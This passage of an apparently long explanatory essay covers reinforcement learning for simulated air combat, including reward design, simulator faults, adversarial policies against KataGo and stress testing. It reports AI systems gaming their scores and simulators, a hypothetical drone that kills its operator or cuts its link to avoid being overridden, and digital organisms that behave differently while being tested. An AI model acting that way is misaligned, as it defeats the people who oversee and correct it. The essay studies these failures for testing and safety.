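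The figure of 4 billion reported for Heron's training must be a count of training steps, although some accounts give it as a count of dogfights. Aviation Week reported at least 4 billion training examples but also "billions of dogfights". *AI Versus Ace* reported 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years of experience, and DIGIT reported over 4 billion simulations. Heron's program made about ten decisions a second, so 4 billion decisions would take 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years, which matches the reported experience. If 4 billion dogfights had fit into 12 years, each would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. If an average fight lasted a minute, the program flew about 6.7 million of them, which is still far more than any pilot could.

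A Heron vice president told Janes that the company won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from aircraft control to tactical decisions, while rivals used expert systems or mixed hierarchies. Its developer also credited smoother control. Heron's program moved the controls about ten times a second, not 50, and held its aim more steadily when the two aircraft came nose to nose. Pope and colleagues found that their own program seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet, while Heron's kept attacking. Their program scored 7 per cent more hits than Heron's in the final, but from further away, where hits did less damage.

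They suspect that this happened because they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten in training, which made survival after a pass worth more than in the contest. Another possible cause is their published score, in which the reward for a hit faded at short range. At 800 feet it was below 2 per cent of its full value, while the penalty for being hit was still at full strength. Training on that score encourages a policy to break off at about 800 feet. DeMay and colleagues warn about this kind of side effect, and Lockheed Martin probably lost some of its fights because of it.

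### The head-on gun attack

Heron's program broke off its head-on attacks only at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The contest's damage formula goes a long way towards explaining why a search would settle on this. At a distance of d feet, an aircraft with its opponent in the gun zone did damage at a rate of

(3000 − d) / 2500 per second,

so a hit at 500 feet was worth ten times as much as one at 2,750 feet. The direction of the shot made no difference. Consider two aircraft flying straight at each other at 200 metres per second each. They cross the whole gun zone in 1.9 seconds, and three-quarters of the damage available in the pass comes in the second half of that distance. A program that stops shooting at 800 feet gives up about 23 per cent of it. Pope and colleagues report that when their program lost these exchanges, Heron's often had only a little health left,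 so 23 per cent could easily have decided a fight.

Once the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, they do no more damage, and at that speed they have less than 0.4 seconds before they collide. The training limits on separation and head-on gun shots exist largely because pilots would have so little time to avoid a collision. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the head of the DARPA programme, said that both aircraft were "routinely" breaking these limits in the simulation. The limits are also useful in war. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who blows up an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues list the altitude limit among the conditions for ending a fight, but not a collision.

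Banger thought that training had put him at a disadvantage. He said the rules build habits, and the program could exploit any discomfort he felt about putting his aircraft where it could hit something. He also said that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. His view is reasonable, since the training limits do not apply in combat and an air force might accept a risk to an uncrewed jet that it would not accept for a person. On this view, the search found something useful that pilots had missed because they were cautious.

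The simulation does not settle whether it did. Debris is as dangerous to an uncrewed aircraft's engine as to a crewed one's, and a collision could destroy an expensive enemy aircraft at the loss of a cheap one, or bring an aircraft down on friendly forces. Aiming also depended on knowing the opponent's exact position. At 1,000 feet, one degree spans about 17 feet, so if a sensor placed the opponent 20 feet to one side of its true position, a nose aimed perfectly at the reported position would miss the zone. The trials showed that a head-on attack wins when position data is exact and collisions have no consequences. An air force would need to test it again with inexact position data and collisions that have consequences.

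### How much a loss should cost

The choice between bold and cautious tactics can depend on a single number in the scoring rule. In a hypothetical example, a bold tactic wins 60 per cent of its fights and loses 20 per cent, while a cautious tactic wins 30 per cent and loses 5 per cent. The remaining fights are draws, which score zero.

| | Wins | Losses | Score if a loss is −1 | Score if a loss is −3 |
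|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 20% | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 |

If a win is worth +1, training favours the bold tactic when the penalty for a loss is less than 2 and the cautious tactic when it is more. The tactics, the simulator and the learning algorithm are the same in both cases. A knockout contest like AlphaDogfight is close to the first case, because one side's loss counts as much as the other side's win. A commander with few aircraft, or with people in them, would probably want something closer to the second.

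Engineers usually set the penalty for losing an aircraft early on, often for practical reasons such as getting the training to work. But the penalty is a judgement about how many aircraft an air force is willing to lose, so someone with the authority to make that judgement should set it. Readers also need to know its value to interpret a result, because a policy's reported "preference" for aggressive tactics may be due more to the penalty than to the nature of air combat.

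Designers can also use the reward to discourage head-on attacks. In *Coordinated Strategies*, the attack policy receives between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the most for a kill from behind and the fewest for one from ahead, and loses 5 points if the opponent destroys its aircraft. If we ignore the smaller terms, a head-on duel in which one aircraft must die is worthwhile only if the policy's chance of winning is greater than five in six. This is a much weaker restriction than a ban, because a policy with very accurate aim would still attack from ahead.

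### Pools of past opponents

Heron trained its program for about five weeks against a league of 102 other programs, which differed in their scores, their networks and how they controlled the aircraft. Lockheed Martin used 30 opponents as well as self-play, and chose the difficult ones more often. Both teams were trying to prevent the cycling that can arise when both sides learn, as in the X-31 work. Plain self-play, in which the learner faces only the latest version of its opponent, is especially prone to cycling.

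*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in a simpler setting. The experiments used small, unarmed quadrotors in an arena six metres square and three metres high. A pursuer tried to keep an evader inside its cone of vision, and the evader tried to get out. In plain self-play, the advantage at first shifted back and forth as the two sides countered each other's tactics. Late in training, the evader's performance collapsed and did not recover. In every run, the pursuer ended up keeping the evader in view more than 90 per cent of the time.

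The team then tried two remedies, both of which keep an archive of past versions. In fictitious self-play the learner meets opponents drawn evenly from the archive. In prioritised fictitious self-play it more often meets those it does badly against. To compare the methods, the team tested the learned policies against opponents with simple scripted behaviour. These are the shares of time that the evader spent in view, using the last version from each method:

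| Training opponents | Learned evader, scripted pursuer (lower is better) | Learned pursuer, scripted evader (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 50% | 42% |
| Archive, drawn evenly | 5% | 81% |
| Archive, hardest more often | 30% | 88% |

Both archives helped a great deal. (The paper's text attributes one of the gains, a rise from 28 to 81 per cent, to the evader, but more time in view is good for the pursuer, so the gain must be the pursuer's.) The third row shows that concentrating on the hardest opponents produced the best pursuer but made the evader six times as visible to a simple scripted chaser as the even archive did. Tang and colleagues describe this as specialisation, with the policies becoming better against sophisticated opponents and slightly more vulnerable to simple ones.

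That trade-off would be worrying in a combat aircraft, since a real enemy may be badly trained, confused or flying a damaged aircraft. The easy fix is to always keep simple opponents in the pool. Lockheed Martin did something like this by giving every opponent at least a 0.2 per cent chance of selection. The pool protects against forgetting, but much less against an opponent unlike any in it, because it can contain only opponents that somebody wrote or that training produced.

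Another approach builds variety into the policy itself. Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) write in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* that ordinary training tends to settle on one dominant way of fighting. Their program first decides whether to use a resource, such as a missile, then picks one of a limited set of learned "tactical modes", and the mode shapes the manoeuvre that follows. They report that it outperformed standard methods with a simulated F-16 carrying weapons and defences. A numbered list of modes might also help a reviewer examine what the aircraft does in each, though the reviewer would still have to work out what each mode means.

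### Fights between groups

The number of possible situations grows very quickly as aircraft are added, and it becomes hard to tell whose action won the fight. *Coordinated Strategies* handles this with two layers of policies. Each aircraft has three low-level policies, for attacking, gaining position and defending, and a commander policy chooses among them. The low-level policies learned in one-against-one fights, first against an aircraft that flew to random points, then against better opponents, then against themselves and finally against a mixture of opponents. The commander then learned in three-against-three fights. Teams mixed F-16s with A-4s, which are older and slower, and all the aircraft fought with guns only.

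In 1,000 test engagements of each size, the layered teams won 90 per cent at three against three, 87 per cent at five against five and 83 per cent at ten against ten, even though the commander had never trained with more than three aircraft on a side. A single policy without layers won none at any size. The commander chose the defensive policy more often as the fights grew, from 4 per cent of the time in the smallest to 7 per cent in the largest.

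The single policy went straight into fights with strong opponents, without the gradual training or the mixed pool that the layered version had. Its total failure therefore shows that the combination of layering and these training methods works, but not how much of the benefit comes from layering. All the opponents also came from the same project and chose among the same low-level policies, so the commander never faced a style of fighting developed elsewhere.

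A team won if it destroyed every opponent and lost if all its own aircraft were gone. A team that destroyed ten aircraft and lost nine would therefore count as a winner, just like one that lost none. The 83 per cent figure does not measure how many aircraft an air force would have left.

### Simulators for long-range combat

Guns-only fights leave out most of modern air combat, and until recently researchers without access to military simulators had few alternatives. Several open simulators now let anyone train policies for combat beyond visual range. Sun and Tan compare theirs, BVR Sim, with three earlier ones, and the differences affect what a search can discover. In BVR Gym the policy steers but the simulator fires the missiles automatically, so a search can't find new ways to time a shot. BVR Sim lets the policy decide when to fire, but by default the simulator picks the target and the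 weapon. A team of policies could therefore learn to launch in sequence, but not to divide the targets between them unless a researcher lets them choose targets.

Details of the missile model matter just as much. In one archived test case, Sun and Tan fired the same missile at the same target from 16.21 nautical miles away, changing only its steering rule. The missile hit after 36 seconds with the simpler rule, and after 28 seconds and at a much higher speed with the more elaborate one. A fighter flying at 300 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres in the eight seconds between those times. A tactic that works by turning away just in time could fail if the real missile steers differently from the simulated one. The designer has to choose a steering rule for the simulation, but the rule in an enemy's missile is usually secret.

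Large fights are also slow to simulate. BVR Sim runs a ten-against-ten fight only about 22 times faster than real time on average, roughly a fifth of its one-against-one speed, with large variation between runs. Training that takes a day for one-against-one fights could therefore take most of a week for ten-against-ten, and longer still because larger fights are harder to learn.

Some projects of this kind are meant only to give pilots ideas. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics* describes experts rerunning an existing simulation by hand until they find a tactic that works well, and proposes a learning program to take over the tedious part. The program may choose only actions that a human could be expected to carry out. This restriction probably rules out some effective tactics, but it means that a pilot can test any tactic the program finds, unlike a head-on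 pass that depends on superhuman aim.

### DARPA's AIR programme and the search for novelty

DARPA's main effort on long-range combat is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022), the agency invited proposals in November 2022 for a four-year programme. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* describes the aim as autonomy for several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range, first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft. The agency lists problems that earlier work avoided, including real sensors, larger engagements, deception, and uncertainty about both the enemy and one's own side, most of which AlphaDogfight left out.

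Half of the programme concerns the simulators. Morris reports in *DARPA, Lockheed Team Up for AI-Enabled Weapons Drones* that Lockheed Martin received $4.6 million to build surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, weapons and electronic warfare. A surrogate is a fast learned model that imitates a slow, detailed one. It makes millions of practice fights practical but adds a second layer of approximation, since the policy learns from an imitation of a simulation. DARPA wants the models to estimate their own uncertainty and to improve with more data. The uncertainty estimates would help if they can identify situations in which the imitation is poor.

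As the number of simulated fights grows, people can no longer watch them all and need a way to find the few that contain a new idea. Li and Castor addressed this problem at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in February 2026, using two-against-two intercepts flown by AIR's programs. They described each fight with 53 features, such as the distance between aircraft, altitude, speed and missiles available, and trained four kinds of prediction model on them. The best model overall predicted the winner correctly in 91.7 per cent of fights. Another, designed for sequences, was correct in 87.8 per cent of fights after one minute.

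A model that can predict the winner of a fight early could save computing time, or help an instructor find the moment when the advantage shifted. But how good 91.7 per cent accuracy is depends on how evenly the sides were matched. If one side won 85 per cent of the fights, a model that always picked that side would be right that often without having learned anything about tactics. High accuracy after one minute could also mean that the starting positions decided many of the fights.

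The title of Li and Castor's study refers to identifying novel tactics, and they say they examined predictions of tactical errors and new game plans as well as outcomes. But the accuracy figures in their abstract are all for outcomes, and predicting a winner is a different task from recognising a new plan. If two aircraft found a new way to split the enemy formation and ended up high, fast and with missiles to spare, the model could correctly predict a win from their altitude, speed and remaining missiles, but its output would not show that the fight was unusual. An earlier analysis by MacAllister, a Lockheed Martin researcher, suggested that only a handful of traditional measures determined who won in the scenario it covered. If that holds more widely, a model can predict winners very accurately while using almost none of the information that distinguishes one plan from another.

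The model's mistakes may be more helpful than its correct predictions. At 91.7 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly predict about 83 of 1,000 fights, few enough for experts to watch. In some, the side that looked beaten would have won through a plan that was new to the model. Others would be lucky shots or simulator errors, and the mistakes would not include new plans that won as predicted. To show that a program can recognise new plans, and not just unexpected results, researchers would need a library of known plans, a set of fights that experts had labelled as old or new without seeing the program's labels, and a count of how often the labels matched. They would also have to decide what counts as new, since a plan may be new to the program but familiar to any squadron, as the Herbst manoeuvre was.

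### What a simulated win rate can establish

A win rate is good evidence for a comparison under fixed conditions. If a policy wins 83 per cent of 1,000 fights, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. That is enough to show that one training method beats another against the same opponents, or that a change to the score made a policy worse. A win rate can also show that a tactic is possible in the simulation, which is enough when the aim is to find ideas.

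Testing a program in many fights gives a precise win rate only against the opponents used in the tests. Before the AlphaDogfight final, Lockheed Martin tested 13 versions of its program in 300 fights each against stand-ins for its rivals and entered the one with the best record, 191 wins and 57 losses. Against Heron's program, it won 4 fights and lost 16. The starting positions also differed from those in the tests, and the best of 13 versions usually owes some of its record to luck, but the main reason was probably that none of the stand-ins fought like Heron's program. Lockheed Martin had seen its rivals' earlier programs fight, and an air force will often know less than that about an enemy.

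Pope and colleagues found that the graphics processor running a network could change the result of a fight. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million on different processors. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the problem shows how finely balanced some of these fights were. An aircraft's own computer is unlikely to be the same model as the one used in training, and even small errors in its sensors will be much larger than one part in a million.

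A win rate is also a very poor measure of safety, because a fight won from a mile behind the opponent and a fight won after avoiding a collision by 100 feet both count as wins. Researchers could fix part of this with almost no extra work. The simulator already calculates every aircraft's position at every step, so a study could publish the closest pass, the lowest altitude and the number of friendly aircraft lost alongside the wins. Someone choosing a policy for a real jet might then see large differences between two policies with the same win rate.

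## Searches for failures: exploited scores, simulator errors and beaten policies

A win rate would be more informative if researchers also published the closest pass and the lowest altitude, but these figures would cover only the fights they ran. The policy may behave worse in other fights. Researchers have found some of these failures by accident, when a search returned a high score for something useless or dangerous. They have found more by training a second program to look for them.

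### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A program can win a simulated dogfight without hitting its opponent if the opponent flies too low. In their AlphaDogfight results, Pope and colleagues counted wins by gun separately from wins "by deck", the altitude limit. A win by deck has some value, because an enemy that hits the ground is lost just as if it had been shot down. But it depends on a mistake that a more careful opponent may not make.

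*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes a learned tactic of this kind. The opponent was a program built by experts, with a protection rule that made it climb whenever it fell below 1,000 metres. The learned policy dived repeatedly, drawing both aircraft down. It then manoeuvred at low altitude until the protection rule took over, and gained an angle advantage. When the opponent fell below 1,000 metres a second time and climbed again, the policy followed it up and won.

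The study calls this "Dive and Chase" and presents it as evidence that a learned policy can outfight an expert-built opponent tactically. That is fair, since a good pilot would also exploit an opponent's predictable habit. But the tactic may be useless against an aircraft without the rule, and it leaves the policy with a habit of diving towards the ground. Researchers could test how much the win depends on the rule by rerunning the fights with the threshold moved to 500 metres or removed.

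Some scores directly reward a win that comes from the opponent breaking a flight limit. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021) gives the learner a reward for a "relative win" if it survives while its opponent is "overloaded", which means leaving the permitted range of altitude or speed or pulling more than 10 g. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, Gavin and Bronz (2026) gave neither side a reward when the other crashed, because they wanted the drones to learn pursuit and evasion, not ways of forcing a crash.

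Gavin and Bronz's evader found another loophole. The pursuers had learned to avoid the arena's walls, so the evader flew close to the walls, where the pursuers tended not to follow. Gavin and Bronz fixed this with a penalty that kept the evader in a central space of 12 by 12 by 6 metres, about 5 per cent of the volume of the 32 by 32 by 16 metre arena. They acknowledge that this restriction limits the practical relevance of their results.

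Ramming is a more obvious loophole. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its final reward only if a missile brings the opponent down, so a collision earns nothing, but it isn't penalized either. The score also subtracts points for distance from the opponent, and a score that subtracts points over time can favor crashing early. Suppose a policy loses 1 point per step while it is far from its opponent and 100 points for a crash that ends the fight. If it cannot catch up and 300 steps remain, it loses 300 points by flying on but only 100 by crashing at once.

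A time limit can also let a policy score higher by avoiding a fight. If a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a policy that would win 30 per cent of its fights and lose 50 per cent averages −0.2, but it could average 0 by running away until time expires. BVR Gym removes this incentive by scoring a time-out the same as a loss.

Designers try to anticipate such combinations. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* sets a penalty of 5 points for leaving the combat area, so that an aircraft that shoots down two opponents and then leaves still ends with a negative score. Each kill is worth less than 2 points. If a kill were worth 1.8 points, however, an aircraft that made three kills and then left would finish 0.4 points ahead, and a search could find that tactic.

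### The drone that "killed its operator"

The most famous story about an exploited score in military aviation never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's report, Hamilton described a drone that trained in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator who had the final say. The drone got points for destroying the sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. In the story, the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

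The story spread around the world within days as an account of a real simulation. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Insider that the service had not run any such simulation and that Hamilton's remarks appeared to have been taken out of context. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

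The story is sound as an illustration. If a drone finds ten sites and the operator forbids four of the attacks, the drone earns six points by obeying and ten by getting rid of the operator. The penalty that the trainers add covers one way of silencing the operator but not another, much like the boundary penalty that works for two kills but might not for three.

The story also assumes that the drone may attack when it receives no reply from its operator, a detail that most retellings omit. If the drone needed approval for each attack, killing the operator or cutting the link would stop it from scoring any more points. The simulator would also have to let the drone destroy the operator and the tower, and the drone would have to discover that tactic by chance during training. The story has no program, simulator or results behind it, so it provides no empirical evidence of how likely any of this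 is.

### A braking force of zero

A search can also raise its score through a fault in the simulator. In one of the best-known cases in aviation, Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved programs to control a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and a computer controls how hard the drums brake. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such stories, and Feldt is one of its many co-authors.

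According to their account, Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some of the programs braked so violently that the force exceeded the largest number the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain on the hook, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft.

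Some details of the retelling are doubtful. Lehman and colleagues date the work to 1997 and put the system on an aircraft carrier, but *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The retelling also calls the fault a floating-point overflow. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a number that grows too large becomes infinity, whereas integers roll over, so the fault may have involved a conversion between the two. These points don't affect the basic story, and the person who ran the experiment contributed to the collection it comes from.

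Feldt's programs had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres and without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g. At the highest speed, even steady braking over the whole distance takes about 1.5 g, which leaves little room for braking late. Feldt evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. On average they met all the limits in 87 per cent of landings, and the best program did so in 96 per cent. Feldt concluded in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002) that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

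Programs that performed almost perfectly on such a hard task were a clear warning of a fault, but a smaller fault might have gone unnoticed. If an error in a missile model raised a policy's win rate from 80 to 85 per cent, the gain would look like ordinary progress.

Feldt evolved many programs to test whether voting could correct the mistakes of individual programs. The benefit was small. On 22 of the 10,000 landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed. Feldt tried all 120 ways of choosing three programs from the ten best, and the majority vote failed less often than the best of the three alone in only 41 of them. Voting also can't correct an error in the simulator, because all the programs learned from the same simulator. Feldt called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" and wrote that it was crucial to keep it free of errors. An air force that combined several learned policies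 by voting would have the same weakness if they all trained in one simulator.

A simulator fault can also produce a record with no failures. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the limit on cable force, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. That may well be right, but an overflow in the force calculation could produce the same record, so someone should check the calculation before choosing a weaker cable.

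Flight simulators share another weakness with the programs in Lehman and colleagues' collection. They calculate motion in small steps, and each step introduces a small error. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, some of which twitched small body parts so fast that the errors added up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. A policy that jerks an aircraft's controls could do something similar if the steps are too coarse. In still air, an aircraft's energy height can't rise faster than its engine allows, so a simulator can check for this with little computation by flagging every fight in which it rises faster.

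Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The stories show that searches have exploited simulators in many kinds of research, but not how often a typical search finds a fault. The collection also leaves out any fault that nobody noticed.

### Opponents trained to beat one policy

A policy trained with a sensible score in an accurate simulator can still lose badly to an opponent unlike those it faced in training. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this with simulated two-legged robots. In one game, a runner tried to reach a finishing line and a blocker tried to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against earlier versions of its opponent, and a normal blocker stopped it 47 per cent of the time.

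The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker solely to beat it. The blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, but the runner still lost 86 per cent of the time. The blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the runner.

Strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time. Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by always giving the runner's network a typical starting position for the blocker as input. The runner then beat the fallen blocker 99 per cent of the time. It had been losing because the sight of the blocker's body put its network into states unlike those of normal play. Hiding opponents is not a solution, however, because it raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent.

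These robots were not especially skilled, and greater skill might have protected them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that idea in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained attackers against a frozen copy, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attackers could try positions on KataGo's network and see its responses, but not its internal numbers.

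The best attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play far better than any human. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones that the attacker could then capture, and KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Yet it lost to human amateurs. The same tactic beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without computer help.

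An obvious response is to train the program against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions based on the attack to the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. The team then trained that attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computing spent on the defended program. The attacker's win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent with only a slight change of method.

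Next, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist it. The final defender could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A new attacker that had taken no part in those rounds beat it 81 per cent of the time when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The new attacker had received less than 5 per cent as much training as the defender. The third defence used a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only opponents that choose moves the way it does may never learn to judge such positions properly.

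The defences stopped the known attacks and made some new ones harder to develop, particularly when the defender searched further ahead. But the team still found a winning attack on every defended program, usually another version of the ring that a human beginner can learn to avoid.

### From Go to air combat

Air combat policies resemble these victims in that many learn by self-play, engineers freeze them before use, and an enemy controls much of what they observe. But an enemy pilot would find such an attack much harder than the researchers did. The researchers had a copy of the victim, could play against it as often as they liked, and risked nothing when an attempt failed. An enemy might have to capture an aircraft or guess at its policy from a few encounters, and could lose a pilot each time the attack failed. Noise in real sensors could also spoil an attack that depends on exact positions.

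Another reason for some optimism is that Gleave and colleagues found victims were less vulnerable when the opponent's body had fewer moving parts to observe. A fighter seen from several miles away amounts to a position, a speed and a heading, so an attacker has much less to manipulate than with a robot's joints. Jamming, decoys and large formations would give an attacker more to manipulate.

Two results from Go are reasons not to rely on these difficulties. The ring attack worked on programs that the attacker had never met, so an enemy might develop an attack using its own similarly trained policies. People could learn the ring attack too, so exploiting at least some weaknesses doesn't require superhuman timing. Attacks can also come from third parties. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied such attacks in games with several participants,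 and simply retraining the victims did not defend them well. One established defence worked in a one-against-one contest when the defender knew about the attacker in advance, but it failed against retrained attackers.

The direct test of an air combat policy is to freeze it and train a new opponent only to beat it. Nobody appears to have published this test for a leading policy, though some recent work comes close. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a flight controller against a second network that tries to destabilise the aircraft, with the two taking turns to learn. This prepares the controller for disturbances, but not for an enemy's tactics. The drones of Gavin and Bronz, and those of Tang and colleagues, trained against archives of past opponents, and a newly trained attacker would test how well that prepared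 them.

Such an experiment would take fairly little compute compared with the original training. A team could give the attacker 5 per cent of the victim's training steps, make it lose points for crashing, and repeat the successful attacks with noisy sensors. Any attack that still worked would be worth showing to a pilot. A team can also search for bad starting situations without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method for this called MADRID, which collects many different settings in which a policy does badly and works whatever kind of program the policy is.

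### Adaptive stress testing

An attacker trained only to win may find failures too unlikely to matter much. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely way a system could fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

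The method puts the adversary in charge of the simulator's chance events, such as errors in the sensors and the way pilots fly. Let xₜ be the chance events at step t, and let p(xₜ | sₜ) be their probability when the situation is sₜ. The adversary looks for the sequence that makes

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ)

as large as possible, on condition that it ends in a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest sum is the most probable one. If one collision needs three events with a chance of 1 in 10 each, its probability is 1 in 1,000. If another needs a single event with a chance of 1 in 100, it is ten times as likely, and the adversary prefers it.

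The adversary receives a reward of log p at each step, which is a small penalty for likely events and a large one for unlikely events. A run that ends without a collision also brings a penalty proportional to how far apart the aircraft stayed. This second penalty is another use of reward shaping, and it lets the adversary measure its progress before it has caused a collision.

Lee and colleagues' method found near-collisions in encounters with one intruding aircraft and with several. It was much better than running random encounters at finding failures, and at finding likely ones. It needs no access to the tested system's internals, so it would also work on a neural network. The team later extended it to compare two systems, searching for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system it was meant to replace did not. An air force could use the same comparison whenever a retrained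 policy replaces an earlier one, because a higher win rate can hide new failures.

The method needs a change before it can be applied to combat. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor gives a bad reading or an airline pilot responds late, but an enemy may choose a manoeuvre precisely because it is rare. Penalising unlikely enemy moves would steer the search away from the kind of trick that beat KataGo. A more suitable test would penalise improbable weather and sensor errors but let the enemy aircraft do anything physically possible.

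A search that finds no failure is encouraging but far from proof that none exists, because the adversary learns by trial and error and can get stuck. Tseng and colleagues saw this happen in their nine rounds of attack and defence. In three of the rounds the attacker did rather badly against its defender, but the attacker from the last round then beat all of those defenders.

The number of clean runs is also weak evidence of safety. The 1 per cent limit on the failure rate after 300 clean engagements holds only if the engagements are random. In an adaptive search, each run depends on earlier ones, and the adversary may have tried 300 variations of the same harmless situation. The search also covers only the failures that someone defined and the events that the simulator includes. Only a proof can rule out every failure, and it holds only under its assumptions.

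A tester can make the result more convincing by starting several searches from different places, using different methods, and checking that the searches can find faults planted on purpose. Engineers also need to keep some tests out of the training loop, because repeatedly retraining a policy until it passes the same stress test may select for passing that test. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, then copied quickly once back in the normal environment.

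## Flight tests of learned behaviour

Searches for failures take place inside a simulator, so an error in the simulator can make all their results wrong. In a flight test, the policy controls a real aircraft, whose sensor data arrives late and whose controls take time to move. But a test team can fly only a few fights in the time a simulator can run millions.

### The first flights on the X-62A

In December 2022, learned policies flew a full-size fighter, the X-62A VISTA, in mock combat. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California can program to handle like other aircraft. Its flight-control software has a separate space from which a policy sends the same commands it would send to a simulated jet. Lockheed Martin's lead flight-controls engineer for the X-62A called this space a "sandbox for autonomy", as The War Zone's *AI Is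 Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reported. A safety pilot on board could disengage the policy at any time, and automatic limits could also disengage it.

AFRL counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, divided between two programmes. Policies from its own programme fought beyond visual range, while those from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had run the AlphaDogfight Trials, fought at close range. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists the developers of the ACE policies as EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and Shield AI, which had bought the AlphaDogfight winner, Heron Systems, in 2021.

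The opponents and weapons in these flights were simulated, so a badly judged head-on pass could not cause a collision. The flights showed that a network trained in a simulator could fly a real jet through combat manoeuvres. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

The teams could fly a policy, change it and fly the new version within hours. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The line count is a poor guide to how much the policies changed. Johns Hopkins APL, which coordinated the changes, says they also covered test points, control laws and the aircraft's own software. Retraining can also change a network's behaviour completely without altering any code, because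 the behaviour depends on the network's weights.

Before the live flights, the team had to add rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Hefron said the earlier simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In those simulations, a policy could have learned to win with turns that would damage a real F-16.

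### The dogfights of September 2023

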